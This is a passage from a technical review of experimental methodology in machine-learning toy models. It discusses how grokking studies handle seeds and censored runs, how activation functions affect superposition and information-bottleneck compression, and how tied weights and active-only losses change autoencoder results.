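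Hampton and colleagues show that the size of the scores matters on its own. With projection, normalisation and weight decay on, raising the multiplier from 2 to 50 increased the average crossing time from 580 to 5,480 epochs. That ninefold change is about as large as some of the differences between networks with and without projection. The factorial therefore cannot rule out score size as the cause of those differences, though this result doesn't show that it is. One way to separate the effects of projection and score size would be to keep projection but multiply the scores by the length the final vector had before projection. If grokking remained fast, score size would not be the explanation.

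### Several settings changing at once

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, studied depth, architecture, activation functions and weight decay on addition modulo 97. One comparison used four-layer multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, at two groups of settings with five seeds each. For the runs that reached both 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy within 400,000 steps, they averaged the number of steps between the two.

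| Activation function | Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.002, width 256 | Learning rate 0.03, weight decay 0.0005, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5; 45,600 steps |
| ReLU | 2 of 5; 266,000 steps | 5 of 5; 196,800 steps |
| Tanh | 3 of 5; 242,667 steps | 2 of 5; 188,000 steps |

GELU was 4.3 times as fast as ReLU at the second group of settings but never succeeded at the first. Manir and Rupa blame weight decay, which they say was too strong at the first group for GELU networks to fit the training data. Another of their experiments partly supports this. At width 512 and learning rate 0.03, GELU networks grokked in all three runs with weight decay 0.001 but could not fit the training data with 0.002. But Manir and Rupa did not repeat that experiment with ReLU, and the two groups also differ in learning rate and width. The results therefore show that GELU's advantage depends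 on the configuration, but not which settings are responsible.

Their finding on depth has a similar weakness. Four-layer GELU networks never grokked at the first group of settings, while eight-layer ones did in three runs of five. But the eight-layer networks also had residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), normalisation and twice the width. Four-layer GELU networks also grokked every time at the second group of settings, so having four layers does not by itself prevent grokking.

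### Retuning each variant

Manir and Rupa's comparison of a transformer with an MLP shows how much retuning can matter. At first the transformer's average delay was 2.18 times the MLP's. With settings they considered standard for each network, including a different optimiser, the ratio fell to 1.11. After they searched for the best weight decay for each, it rose to 1.90, which they treat as definitive.

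The last change needs care because the best of several noisy averages is usually partly luck. The search used three seeds per value and selected a weight decay of 5.0 for the transformer, with an average delay of 24,000 steps. In the final comparison, which used five seeds, that setting averaged 50,800 steps, the same as the old value of 1.0. The ratio rose only because the MLP's delay fell from 45,600 steps to 26,800. A researcher should therefore choose settings on one group of seeds, report results from another, and do the same amount of searching for each variant.

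Retuning adds runs: the two searches took 39 and the final comparison took ten, for a total of 49 to test a single two-way choice. Hampton and colleagues used one learning rate for most of their factorial, so some of the combinations with no successes might work at a different rate. Retuning has to leave the assumption under test unchanged. For example, a study of whether grokking needs weight decay can retune the learning rate but not the weight decay.

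### How many seeds

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often a transformer with 11,856 weights grokked, instead of relying on single runs. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding errors, but it changed whether the model grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. The overall success rate stayed about the same. A researcher with one run per thread count could easily have concluded that the number of threads controls grokking.

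Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise when each condition has ten seeds. By the same 95% interval method, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, no successes in ten with a rate as high as 28%, and no successes in five with a rate as high as 43%. Manir and Rupa's results are therefore good evidence that GELU does better at the second group of settings than at the first. They are only weak evidence that ReLU beats GELU at the first group, where ReLU succeeded twice and GELU never did. Using the same seeds for both conditions, as Ootani does, helps because the data split and the order of the training examples then match.

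Running more seeds does not help if every run succeeds. With 2,000 training examples, Ootani's networks grokked in all 20 runs for a modulus of 8 and in 7 of 20 for a modulus of 10. With 3,000 examples, 39 of 40 runs succeeded across both moduli, and the difference disappeared. In Hampton and colleagues' networks with all four settings on, removing projection leaves the number of successful runs at ten but raises the average time from 820 epochs to 9,420. Using a baseline near the threshold for success, or a measure without a ceiling, can reveal effects that don't change the number of successful runs.

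*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) kept only runs with a clean, delayed transition, which on one task meant 24 of 508. Choosing runs by their outcome makes sense for studying the transition itself, but the selected runs cannot show how often networks grok.

### Runs that never reach the criterion

Statisticians call a run censored if it has not met the criterion when the experiment ends. Averaging only the successful runs can make an unreliable variant look fast, so Hampton and colleagues also report the restricted mean, which counts every censored run as taking the full 50,000 epochs. With projection and normalisation on and weight decay off, the nine successful runs without the multiplier average 911 epochs, against 1,240 for the ten with it. Including the one failed run raises the mean without the multiplier to 5,820 epochs, so the multiplier appears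 to slow training when only successes are averaged but to speed it up under the restricted mean.

The same correction reverses the ranking of Manir and Rupa's two-layer and eight-layer networks by training time. Among successful runs, test accuracy passed 99% after an average of 74,000 steps with two layers and about 35,000 with eight. But one of the five two-layer runs and two of the five eight-layer runs failed. If each failed run is counted as 400,000 steps, the averages become 139,200 for two layers and 181,200 for eight.

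A restricted mean depends on when training stops. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) warns that if all runs of a variant fail, its restricted mean is the length of the experiment. It would be misleading to divide 50,000 by 1,240 and say that projection makes grokking 40 times faster without weight decay, because doubling the length of the experiment might double the ratio. Reporting the number of successes beside the restricted mean avoids this.

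### First crossing and lasting success

A network can pass 95% and later fall below it. Hampton and colleagues compared the complete configuration, including the special initialisation, with the plain network on five divisions of the data and five seeds. They preregistered the first crossing of 95% as the outcome, recording this choice before the runs, and trained every network for the full 50,000 epochs. With two layers, all 50 runs crossed, after an average of 1,608 epochs for the complete configuration and 18,368 for the plain network. At the end of training, 20 of the 25 networks with the complete configuration were still above 95%, compared with 23 of the 25 plain networks.

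After first rising above 95%, 7 of the 25 networks with the complete configuration fell back to 95% or below at least once before the end of the run, compared with 22 of the plain ones. The complete configuration looks more stable by this measure but slightly less stable by the other. Hampton and colleagues chose both measures after seeing the results, and a difference of three runs in 25 is small, so new runs are needed to settle the question. If they had stopped each run soon after it succeeded, as they did in most of their other experiments, they would not have seen the relapses.

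The time of measurement matters for claims about mechanism too. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that measures of the complexity of a network's internal representation can be three to five times higher when test accuracy rises than after the network settles. A preregistered target result for grokking could therefore include the epoch of the first crossing, along with test accuracy and any measure of mechanism at epoch 50,000. The preregistration should also state how the researcher will count failed runs and which settings they may retune for each variant.

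## Changing the activation function

With the opposed weights W = [1, −1], the raw readouts of the two features in the superposition autoencoder are h and −h, where h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU decoder recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but a linear decoder cannot.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add an offset. If the two features are independent and each has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with x₁ is v. The best multiplier is v/(2v) = 1/2, and the score is R² = v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2 at any sparsity. Apart from the offset, the decoder outputs half of x₁ minus half of x₂, so the second feature changes the estimate of x₁ whenever it is active.

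### Which property of ReLU does the work

ReLU is zero for negative inputs, linear for positive inputs, and has a sharp corner where the two meet. Other activation functions share only some of these properties, so testing them can help show which one superposition depends on.

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, with tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Suppose two features are stored in opposite directions and only one is active, with value x and output f. The output for the absent feature is then −f, and the total squared error is (x − f)² + f², which is at least x²/2. Dropping one feature also gives an average error of x²/2, because the dropped feature is the active one half the time. Storing both therefore brings almost no benefit. Shifting the curve with a bias doesn't help, because most inputs are empty when features are sparse, and their outputs have to stay near zero.

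The sigmoid is tanh rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so its output never falls below zero. With weights √7 × [1, −1] and biases of −3.5, when only one feature is active, the squared error on that feature averages about 0.005, compared with 1/3 if the network drops it. The output for the inactive feature stays below 0.03. Superposition in this example therefore needs the lower bound at zero, but doesn't need ReLU's sharp corner or linear section.

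GELU only approximately zeroes negative inputs. It turns 0.5 into 0.35 and −0.5 into −0.15, so some interference gets through. The best compromise has squared weights of about 1.2, and the total squared error for a lone active feature then averages 0.022, less than a seventh of the error from dropping a feature. GELU is also closer to ReLU on larger numbers. It leaves 5 almost unchanged and turns −5 into almost zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU would therefore matter less if feature values ran from 0 to 10 instead of the arbitrarily chosen 0 to 1.

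With more dimensions, interference can be much smaller than the signal. Functions that shrink small numbers of either sign, such as the odd powers in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), could then filter out the interference without a floor.

### Six output functions in the autoencoder

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, an MIT project from 2023, compared six output functions in the autoencoder with tied weights: the four above, plus SiLU, which is very similar to GELU, and SoLU, which multiplies each readout by a weight that depends on the readout's size relative to the others. One experiment compressed ten features of decreasing importance into five dimensions, and another compressed two features into one dimension at many combinations of sparsity and importance.

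| Output function | Ten features in five dimensions | Two features in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Opposite pairs when features are sparse | Features share the dimension when active less than about 10% of the time |
| GELU and SiLU | Many opposite pairs, with one feature of each pair dominant | Often only one feature stored, even when features are very sparse |
| Sigmoid | Many overlaps as soon as features are at all sparse | Similar to ReLU |
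| Tanh | Only the most important features stored | Close to a linear network, except near equal importance |
| SoLU | Overlaps at every sparsity | Heavy sharing, but a preference for the more important feature when dense |

Superposition persisted with every replacement except tanh, and this fits the calculation. The MIT study similarly attributes the difference between sigmoid and tanh to the features never being negative, which makes the lower half of tanh's range useless to the network.

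The GELU result with two features is harder to explain. For equally important and very sparse features, the opposed pair has a much lower loss than a single stored feature, and the larger GELU networks did form such pairs. Training may have failed to find the better solution. All the networks started from Xavier initialisation, which draws random weights at a scale set by the layer widths, and the study lists this as a limitation. With only two weights, a random start gives both the same sign half the time, and one of them then has to pass through zero for the pair to become opposed. A researcher could test this explanation by starting a GELU network from opposed weights. If the weights stay opposed, GELU permits superposition but training does not always find it.

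According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that the starting weights can make neurons respond to several features even when the network has room to keep them apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the same work as evidence that this overlap can persist without being necessary for performance. An activation function that seems to cause overlap may therefore only have preserved it from the start of training. To separate these effects, the experiment would have to test each activation function with the same set of initialisations.

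### When the count changes with the function

A third experiment in the MIT project compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. Only the ReLU networks showed the plateaus at 1 and 1/2 dimensions per feature that Elhage and colleagues had found. At high sparsity, the sigmoid and SoLU networks seemed to pack nearly 20 features into each dimension, although 200 features in 20 dimensions can average at most ten per dimension.

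This is probably because the project counted features by summing the squared weights, as Elhage and colleagues did, and long weight vectors inflate that sum. A sigmoid's output gets near 0 or 1 only for large positive or negative inputs, so its weights grow. In the sigmoid example above, the squared weights sum to 14, so this method would count 14 features in a dimension that holds two.

This also weakens the finding that only ReLU produces plateaus. An opposite pair in a GELU network, with squared weights of 1.2 each, would appear at 0.42 dimensions per feature instead of 1/2. If the best weight length changes with sparsity, the plateau would slope and could be hard to recognise. The dimensionality Dᵢ would be 1/2 for both the ReLU and GELU pairs, so measuring it could settle whether the geometry changed.

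Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found better evidence that details of the results depend on the activation function. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood had reproduced the ReLU results, but that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. These diagrams map where features are dropped, share dimensions or get their own dimension. Scherlis and colleagues compared quadratic functions, ReLU and GELU in both the autoencoder and their own network. In their own network, all three gave the same broad pattern, with sharp changes for mildly sparse features and a region of superposition for sparser ones. But whenever they changed that network's activation function, they also changed the function it had to compute to match, so each network had a task that suited it. An autoencoder has to reproduce the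 same inputs whatever its output function.

These experiments suggest that superposition in general does not depend on ReLU, as long as its replacement can filter out interference. The boundaries do depend on the activation function, and the evidence on geometry is unclear.

Other results depend on other properties of the activation function. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a two-layer network generalised on modular addition with GELU or a quadratic function but not with tanh. This was expected from an analysis in which generalisation depends on the squared term of the function's power series, which tanh lacks. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) reports that, for one kind of data, tanh and sigmoid autoencoders partly recovered a hidden direction that linear and ReLU autoencoders missed, again as the theory predicted.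 Such predictions make swapping activation functions more informative, because the researcher knows in advance which functions should fail.

### A compression phase in tanh networks

Mutual information, which also depends on the activation function, was central to a long dispute about why neural networks generalise. Written I(X;T), it is the number of bits that a layer's activity T reveals about the input X. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good layer keeps information about the correct label and discards the rest.

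Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested this on a small classification task in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, so a layer could hold at most 12 bits of information about them. The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, with tanh in all but the last. To measure the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into.

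Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in 50 networks with different starting weights. For a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands more, the layers lost information about the input, which the researchers called compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. The two phases also appeared with another classification rule, other amounts of data and other numbers of layers. These checks did not test whether the result depended on the tanh function or the bins.

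### Saturation and the choice of bins

Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU networks generalised well, but their hidden layers showed no compression. Networks with softplus, a smoothed ReLU, and deep linear networks also showed no compression. Networks with softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, showed modest compression.

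They explained the pattern with a single hidden neuron, h = tanh(wX), where X follows a standard bell curve. Once the output is binned, each input leads to exactly one bin, so the estimated information equals the entropy of the bins, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread over them. For small w, the outputs crowd around zero, and they spread over more bins as w grows. When w becomes very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the entropy falls towards one bit, as for a coin toss. About 9% of outputs fall into the two outermost of the 30 bins at w = 1, and about 87% do at w = 10. With ReLU, half the outputs stay at zero, but the other half keep spreading over more bins as w grows, so the estimate only rises.

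Training usually makes weights grow, so this would produce a fitting phase and then a compression phase in a tanh network. However, the neuron hasn't strictly lost any information, because tanh always gives different outputs for different inputs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that the true mutual information in a noiseless tanh network is constant if there are finitely many inputs and infinite if they vary continuously, so it cannot rise and fall during training.

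In their most telling experiment, Saxe et al. kept the tanh network and its training the same and changed only the bins. They spaced the bins equally over each neuron's total input instead of its output, which put many more bins near −1 and 1. Compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest layers, closest to the output, showed some compression near the end.

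They also found that tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used all the training data, which removes the randomness that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as the cause of compression. Compression was also supposed to help networks generalise, but tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data overfitted despite compressing. These results count against the theory even if one accepts the original bins.

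### Adaptive bins and exact calculations

The dispute began before the paper by Saxe et al. was published. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that, during its public review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe et al. did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also offered a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe et al. responded with two further estimators and found no compression in ReLU networks with either.

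In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell found a weakness in how Saxe et al. had measured information in ReLU networks. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so Saxe et al. had spread 100 bins over the whole range of activity seen during training. But the largest activity differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If a layer's activity was small, all of it could fall into the lowest bin, and growing activity would then look like growing information.

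Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activity values. They trained 50 networks for each activation function. Tanh still gave the strongest compression, but ELU and Swish (also called SiLU), which do not level off at both ends, gave some too. Softplus also gave some after it was shifted to centre it, although the shifted function is almost the same as ordinary softplus.

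ReLU networks behaved differently depending on their starting point. Some compressed first and then gained information, some only gained it, and in others the amount of information hardly changed. The average over all 50 networks was nearly flat, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of compression in every network. A penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly, so the effect of the activation function depended on another training setting. Across networks, compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

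Adaptive bins remove one artefact, but they still discard precision that the network has. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this by training networks whose neurons could take only 256 values. They could then calculate the information exactly by counting the distinct states of each layer. On the original task, the output layer compressed in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one of the tanh network. They also saw small compression phases in a ReLU network that passed images of handwritten digits through just two neurons. Wider networks lost so little information that the measure stayed at its maximum.

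### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, argue that even these calculations can mislead. A layer of eight neurons with 256 values each has about 10¹⁹ possible states. If nearly every example produces a different state, the estimate will be about the logarithm of the number of examples, whatever the true value is. This objection is serious for the digit images, which are a sample from a much larger set, but weaker for the original task, where Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs. In that task, a value of 12 bits correctly shows that each input produces a different state.

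Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks in which each neuron in the layers under study outputs only 0 or 1, and measured only layers small enough for the amount of data. In most experiments, information fell by at least 25% from its peak. Their definition may explain some of this, because it counts any fall from the peak, and in the examples they plotted the peak came at the first epoch. The rank correlation between remaining information and accuracy had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.76, where networks that compressed more did better, to 0.86, where they did worse. Since a neuron that outputs only 0 or 1 is always saturated, these networks cannot show whether ReLU networks compress.

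Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed the quantity being measured. With ordinary binned information, they found compression for tanh but not for ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or Swish. They then used a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination, and found compression for all five. This doesn't support the 2017 claim, because it concerns a different quantity. Their ordinary-bin result for Swish also differs from that of Chelombiev and colleagues, who found compression using adaptive bins.

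Later work supports part of the original observation but interprets it differently. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added noise to the neurons themselves, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. This mutual information fell during training because inputs with the same label moved closer together in the layer's activity. They concluded that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring this clustering. Geiger (2020) reviewed the literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and similarly concluded that the compression in information-plane plots is often geometric and need not involve any loss of information. The claim that tanh networks cluster their activity is therefore better supported than the claim that they discard information about their inputs.

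### Testing the measure along with the function

The table arranges the results for the original task by measure and activation function. It covers only the hidden layers.

| Measure | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bins of output (Saxe et al.) | Compression | None |
| Equal bins of input to the neuron (Saxe et al.) | None in most layers | Not reported |
| Adaptive bins (Chelombiev and colleagues) | Strong compression | Varies between networks; flat on average |
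| Exact count with 256 values per neuron (Lorenzen and colleagues) | Last hidden layer only | None |

Changing the bins can remove compression from the tanh network and reveal it in some ReLU networks, so the comparison of tanh with ReLU in the first row alone does not establish that the activation function decides whether a network compresses. A researcher who replaces an activation function should therefore treat the measure as another assumption and try at least two measures on both the baseline and the variant. If the variant needs new bins or a new scale, the researcher should also apply them to the baseline.

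Some checks need no further training. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so a measure that changes depends on the scale of the activity. Measures that use bins of fixed width change under this rescaling, whereas those that use the adaptive bins of Chelombiev and colleagues do not.

Another check is to try the measure on data with a known answer. Nothnagel and Geiger applied their entropy estimate to 1,000 random binary strings. It was accurate for short strings but began to underestimate the entropy at about seven or eight digits, and for longer strings it levelled off near ten bits however high the true entropy was. They used this limit to decide which layers to measure.

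The autoencoder's R² count means the same thing for every activation function, so a researcher can keep it unchanged when swapping ReLU for GELU. Training networks with each function from several initialisations, using a separate learning rate and feature scale for each function, would then show whether a difference comes from the function or from the rest of the setup.

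## Untying the weights and changing the loss

Replacing ReLU leaves two other choices in the superposition autoencoder unchanged. The decoder still reuses the encoder's weights, and the loss counts errors on absent and active features equally.

### One vector or two

A tied network writes feature i into the narrow layer along the vector Wᵢ and reads it back along the same vector. Feature j therefore affects the readout of feature i by Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the same amount that i affects the readout of j, so the interference matrix WᵀW is symmetric. The network also can't write a feature strongly and read it weakly.

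An untied decoder has its own vectors Vᵢ, so the interference matrix becomes VᵀW, which need not be symmetric. Its rank (the number of independent rows) still cannot exceed the number of dimensions m. Perfect linear recovery of n features requires VᵀW to be the identity matrix, which has rank n, so it is impossible when n is larger than m, even with untied weights.

For the pair of features in one dimension, the tied weights [1, −1] give interference of −1 in both directions. An untied network could write with [3, −1] and read with [1/3, −1]. A ReLU decoder still recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but the second feature now interferes with the first at a strength of −1/3, and the first with the second at −3. With active values uniform between 0 and 1, the average loss falls from p²/3 to 25p²/81, or by about 7%. The loss on the first feature falls by more than the loss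 on the second rises, so the symmetric pair is not the best untied solution even when the features are equally important. The change is small, but a target result that required exactly opposite vectors of equal length would fail.

### The linear case

Without an activation function, tying the weights does not raise the minimum loss. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyses networks with separate encoder and decoder matrices. These networks reach their lowest loss by projecting the data onto their principal subspace, the m-dimensional space that captures as much of the data's variation as possible. A tied network can make the same projection.

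The untied network can reach this minimum in many more ways. For any invertible matrix G, replacing the encoder W with GW and the decoder Vᵀ with VᵀG⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. G can therefore stretch and shear the narrow layer, whereas a tied network allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between feature directions.

This can mislead a researcher who looks only at the encoder. Suppose that two features in two dimensions have encoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) and decoder vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). Then VᵀW is the identity, so neither feature interferes with the other. But the encoder vectors are 45 degrees apart, and the dimensionality Dᵢ of the first feature is 1/2, the same as for a feature in an opposite pair. Claims about individual directions, unlike claims about the minimum loss, therefore depend on tying the weights.

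Weight decay narrows the choice of weights. If the penalty is λ times the sum of all squared weights, Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. For one input and one neuron, any weights with vw = 1 give zero loss when there is no penalty. With an input of squared size 4 and λ = 1, only v = w = 0.87 and v = w = −0.87 minimise the penalised loss. The penalty also reduces vw to 0.75, so the output is too small. In larger networks, the penalty removes a principal direction if the total squared size of the data along it is below λ.

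Using weight decay to fix the directions of an untied network is therefore a second change to the experiment. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay matters in a nonlinear toy network too, with strong superposition when weight decay was small but only about as many stored features as dimensions when it was large. Weight decay also affects how networks arrange correlated features.

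Tying the weights can appear to increase the error when the increase actually comes from fixing the length of the feature vectors. For n independent features with mean zero and equal variance, represented in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder has a total error of n − m times that variance. A tied decoder with evenly spread vectors of length one has an error n/m times as large. For three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, these errors are 1 and 1.5 times the variance. Shortening each vector to about 0.82 reduces the tied decoder's error to 1 times the variance as well.

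*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* explains why a tied linear network can't do better than this. Each eigenvalue a of WᵀW lowers the loss by 2a − a² variances, which is at most one, and at most m eigenvalues can be non-zero.

### Three features at 120 degrees

The tied triangle with a ReLU already recovers lone features, so an untied decoder can help only when several features are active. If the encoder keeps its three unit vectors and the decoder must still recover lone features perfectly without biases, then V₁·W₁ must equal 1, and V₁·W₂ and V₁·W₃ must be zero or negative. Because the three encoder vectors add up to zero, V₁·W₂ and V₁·W₃ must add up to −1.

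The tied decoder splits this interference evenly, with −1/2 from each of the other features. An untied decoder can split it unevenly, as 0 and −1, but cannot reduce the total. An uneven split helps if features 1 and 2 often occur together but never with feature 3. The decoder can then make all the interference on features 1 and 2 come from feature 3, and recover the pair perfectly. If the features are independent with uniform values and no more than two are active, the even split is already the best.

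Untying the decoder does not remove the collision between three equally active features and an empty input. Retraining the encoder could only move it, because any three vectors in a plane have some collision of this kind. For example, if W₃ = W₁ + W₂, then feature 3 alone has the same encoding as features 1 and 2 together. Training may be able to move the collision to inputs that are rare in the data.

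### Evidence from untied networks

Few published experiments change only the tying. Researchers still often build toy networks with tied weights, as in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025). Bereska and colleagues also tied the weights of the sparse autoencoders they used to estimate features, accepting a possible reduction in accuracy so that each feature would have one direction.

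In the best-known untied example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input. Its narrow layer has ReLU neurons, and active inputs lie between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, but features shared neurons when they were sparse enough.

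Elhage and colleagues also found an asymmetric arrangement that tied weights would not allow. One neuron might receive two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and feed their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature then affects its own output with strength 1, but the first feature affects the second output with strength 4, while the second affects the first output with strength only 1/4. Another neuron suppresses the second output when the first feature would wrongly activate it, and the final ReLU removes the resulting negative value.

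This network shows that superposition can occur without tied weights. It does not measure the effect of untying them, because Elhage and colleagues also changed the task, the input range and the activation in the narrow layer.

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of tied and untied weights, using a system that learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The system stored three features in two dimensions, with encoder vectors of length one and a linear decoder. One action never made features 1 and 2 active together, so the best encoder for that action gave them the same direction, even when the decoder had its own weights. If the system then took another action that activated both features, the penalty from interference was 1 with tied weights and 1/(1 + η)² with untied weights, where η is the variance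 of the noise in the narrow layer.

Untying therefore hardly helps when there is very little noise, but at η = 1 it cuts the penalty to a quarter, because the best decoder uses smaller weights when the signal is noisy. The tied decoder could not do this because its vectors had to have length one, so this comparison mixes the effects of tying and fixed lengths.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many dimensions a linear decoder needs to recover n features accurately for every combination of up to k active ones. With tied weights, a number proportional to k² log n is enough, because the feature vectors can be chosen so nearly orthogonal that k of them together cause little interference. The lower bound, which also holds when the encoder and decoder are chosen separately, is proportional to (k²/log k) log(n/k), so untying the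 weights can improve the dependence on k by little more than a logarithmic factor.

The same paper shows that the encoder's geometry may reveal little. Garg and colleagues add one large vector to every encoder vector and a second large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every decoder vector. All the encoder vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and each is nearly orthogonal to its own decoder vector, but the network still recovers the features. This cannot happen if all the vectors have lengths close to one and the recovery error is small, because each feature's encoder and decoder vectors then nearly coincide.

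In Garg and colleagues' setting, adding biases and a ReLU does not greatly reduce the required width. ReLU helps much more in the two-feature example because R² is an average in which rare combinations count for little, whereas Garg and colleagues require success on every allowed combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) covers both worst-case recovery and recovery that succeeds with high probability, but its decoder again reads each feature along the direction that stores it.

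Tying matters much more in some networks with an activation function in the narrow layer. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) studied such networks on data with a few strong directions of variation. Networks with an S-shaped activation function failed to learn when their weights were tied, but learned the principal components one after another when the weights were untied.

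A single tanh neuron with an encoder weight of 0.1 and a decoder weight of 10 nearly reproduces its input, turning 1 into 0.997 and 3 into 2.91. A tied neuron cannot do this because it uses the same weight to encode and decode. If that weight is small, the output is too small, and if it is large, tanh levels off and the neuron gives nearly the same output for 1 and 3. The original superposition autoencoder avoids this problem because its narrow layer is linear.

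A researcher could test the superposition autoencoder directly by training three versions on the same data: one tied, one untied but starting from equal encoder and decoder vectors, and one untied with separate random starts. The same R² count applies to all three. The researcher would measure interference with VᵀW instead of the angles between encoder vectors.

### Scoring only the active features

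The usual squared error penalises the network both for giving an active feature the wrong value and for giving an absent feature a nonzero value. When features are sparse, nearly all the outputs belong to absent features, so dropping their errors from the loss changes the task much more than, for instance, replacing squared errors with fourth powers.

The table shows the average squared error of a linear network with tied weights, no biases, 100 features and two dimensions, when one feature is active with a value of 1.

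| Arrangement of the 100 features | Error on the active feature | Error on all features |
|---|---|---|
| All dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Two stored at right angles, 98 dropped | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unit vectors spread evenly around a circle | 0 | 49 |
| All stored along the same unit vector | 0 | 99 |

The circle is perfect under the active-only loss but 49 times worse than storing nothing under the usual loss, because the active feature also produces large outputs for many absent ones. Shortening the vectors lowers the total error to 0.98 at best.

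Training with this kind of loss can fit dozens of features into two dimensions. In one experiment, every input contained a target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and other features could add values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. When tested on one feature at a time, the trained network gave the highest output to the correct feature for 31 of the 100 features. When the training inputs contained only the target, it could do this for more than 50.

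The second result is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. If only the target is active, its output is its value times the squared length of its vector. Training can therefore change the vector's length but not its direction, which stays as the random starting weights set it. The last row of the table shows that separating the directions would not lower the loss. It would if other features had small values, because overlapping vectors would then disturb the target's output.

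A network trained this way doesn't have to indicate which features are absent, because the loss selects which output to score. To use the representation without that information, a later layer would have to pick out the largest output, a nonlinear operation. This works for any number of distinct directions if their vectors have equal length and only one feature is active, since a vector's dot product with itself is then larger than with any other. Picking the largest output does not reliably recover several active features or their values.

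The R² test shows the difference because it includes inputs where a feature is absent. No linear decoder can achieve an average R² above 0.02 for 100 independent features of equal variance compressed into two dimensions. The active-only result is therefore consistent with the finding that linear autoencoders gain nothing from superposition under the usual loss.

A loss that counts only errors on active features may still suit some tasks. In Shi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning problem, only those errors reduce the reward, so two features that never occur together can share a direction without reducing it. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a high score for a wrong token lowers that probability and so raises the loss.

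A researcher could also change the loss gradually by multiplying errors on absent features by a number α between 0 and 1. With two equally important, very sparse features in one dimension, and again no activation function, dropping one feature gives an average error of 1/2 when a single feature is active with a value of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, with the best vector length, gives an error of α/(1 + α). The two errors are equal under the usual loss, where α = 1, and sharing the dimension gives the lower error for any smaller α. But the best linear decoder still has an R² of only 1/2 for each feature. So with α below 1, a target result that requires only overlapping directions would hold without a ReLU, but one that requires an R² of 0.9 would fail.

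## Replacing independent features with correlated ones

The comparisons of activation functions and decoders mostly used independent features, but features in real data often occur together. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Correlations affect the basic trade-off in the superposition autoencoder because they determine whether interference is always harmful.

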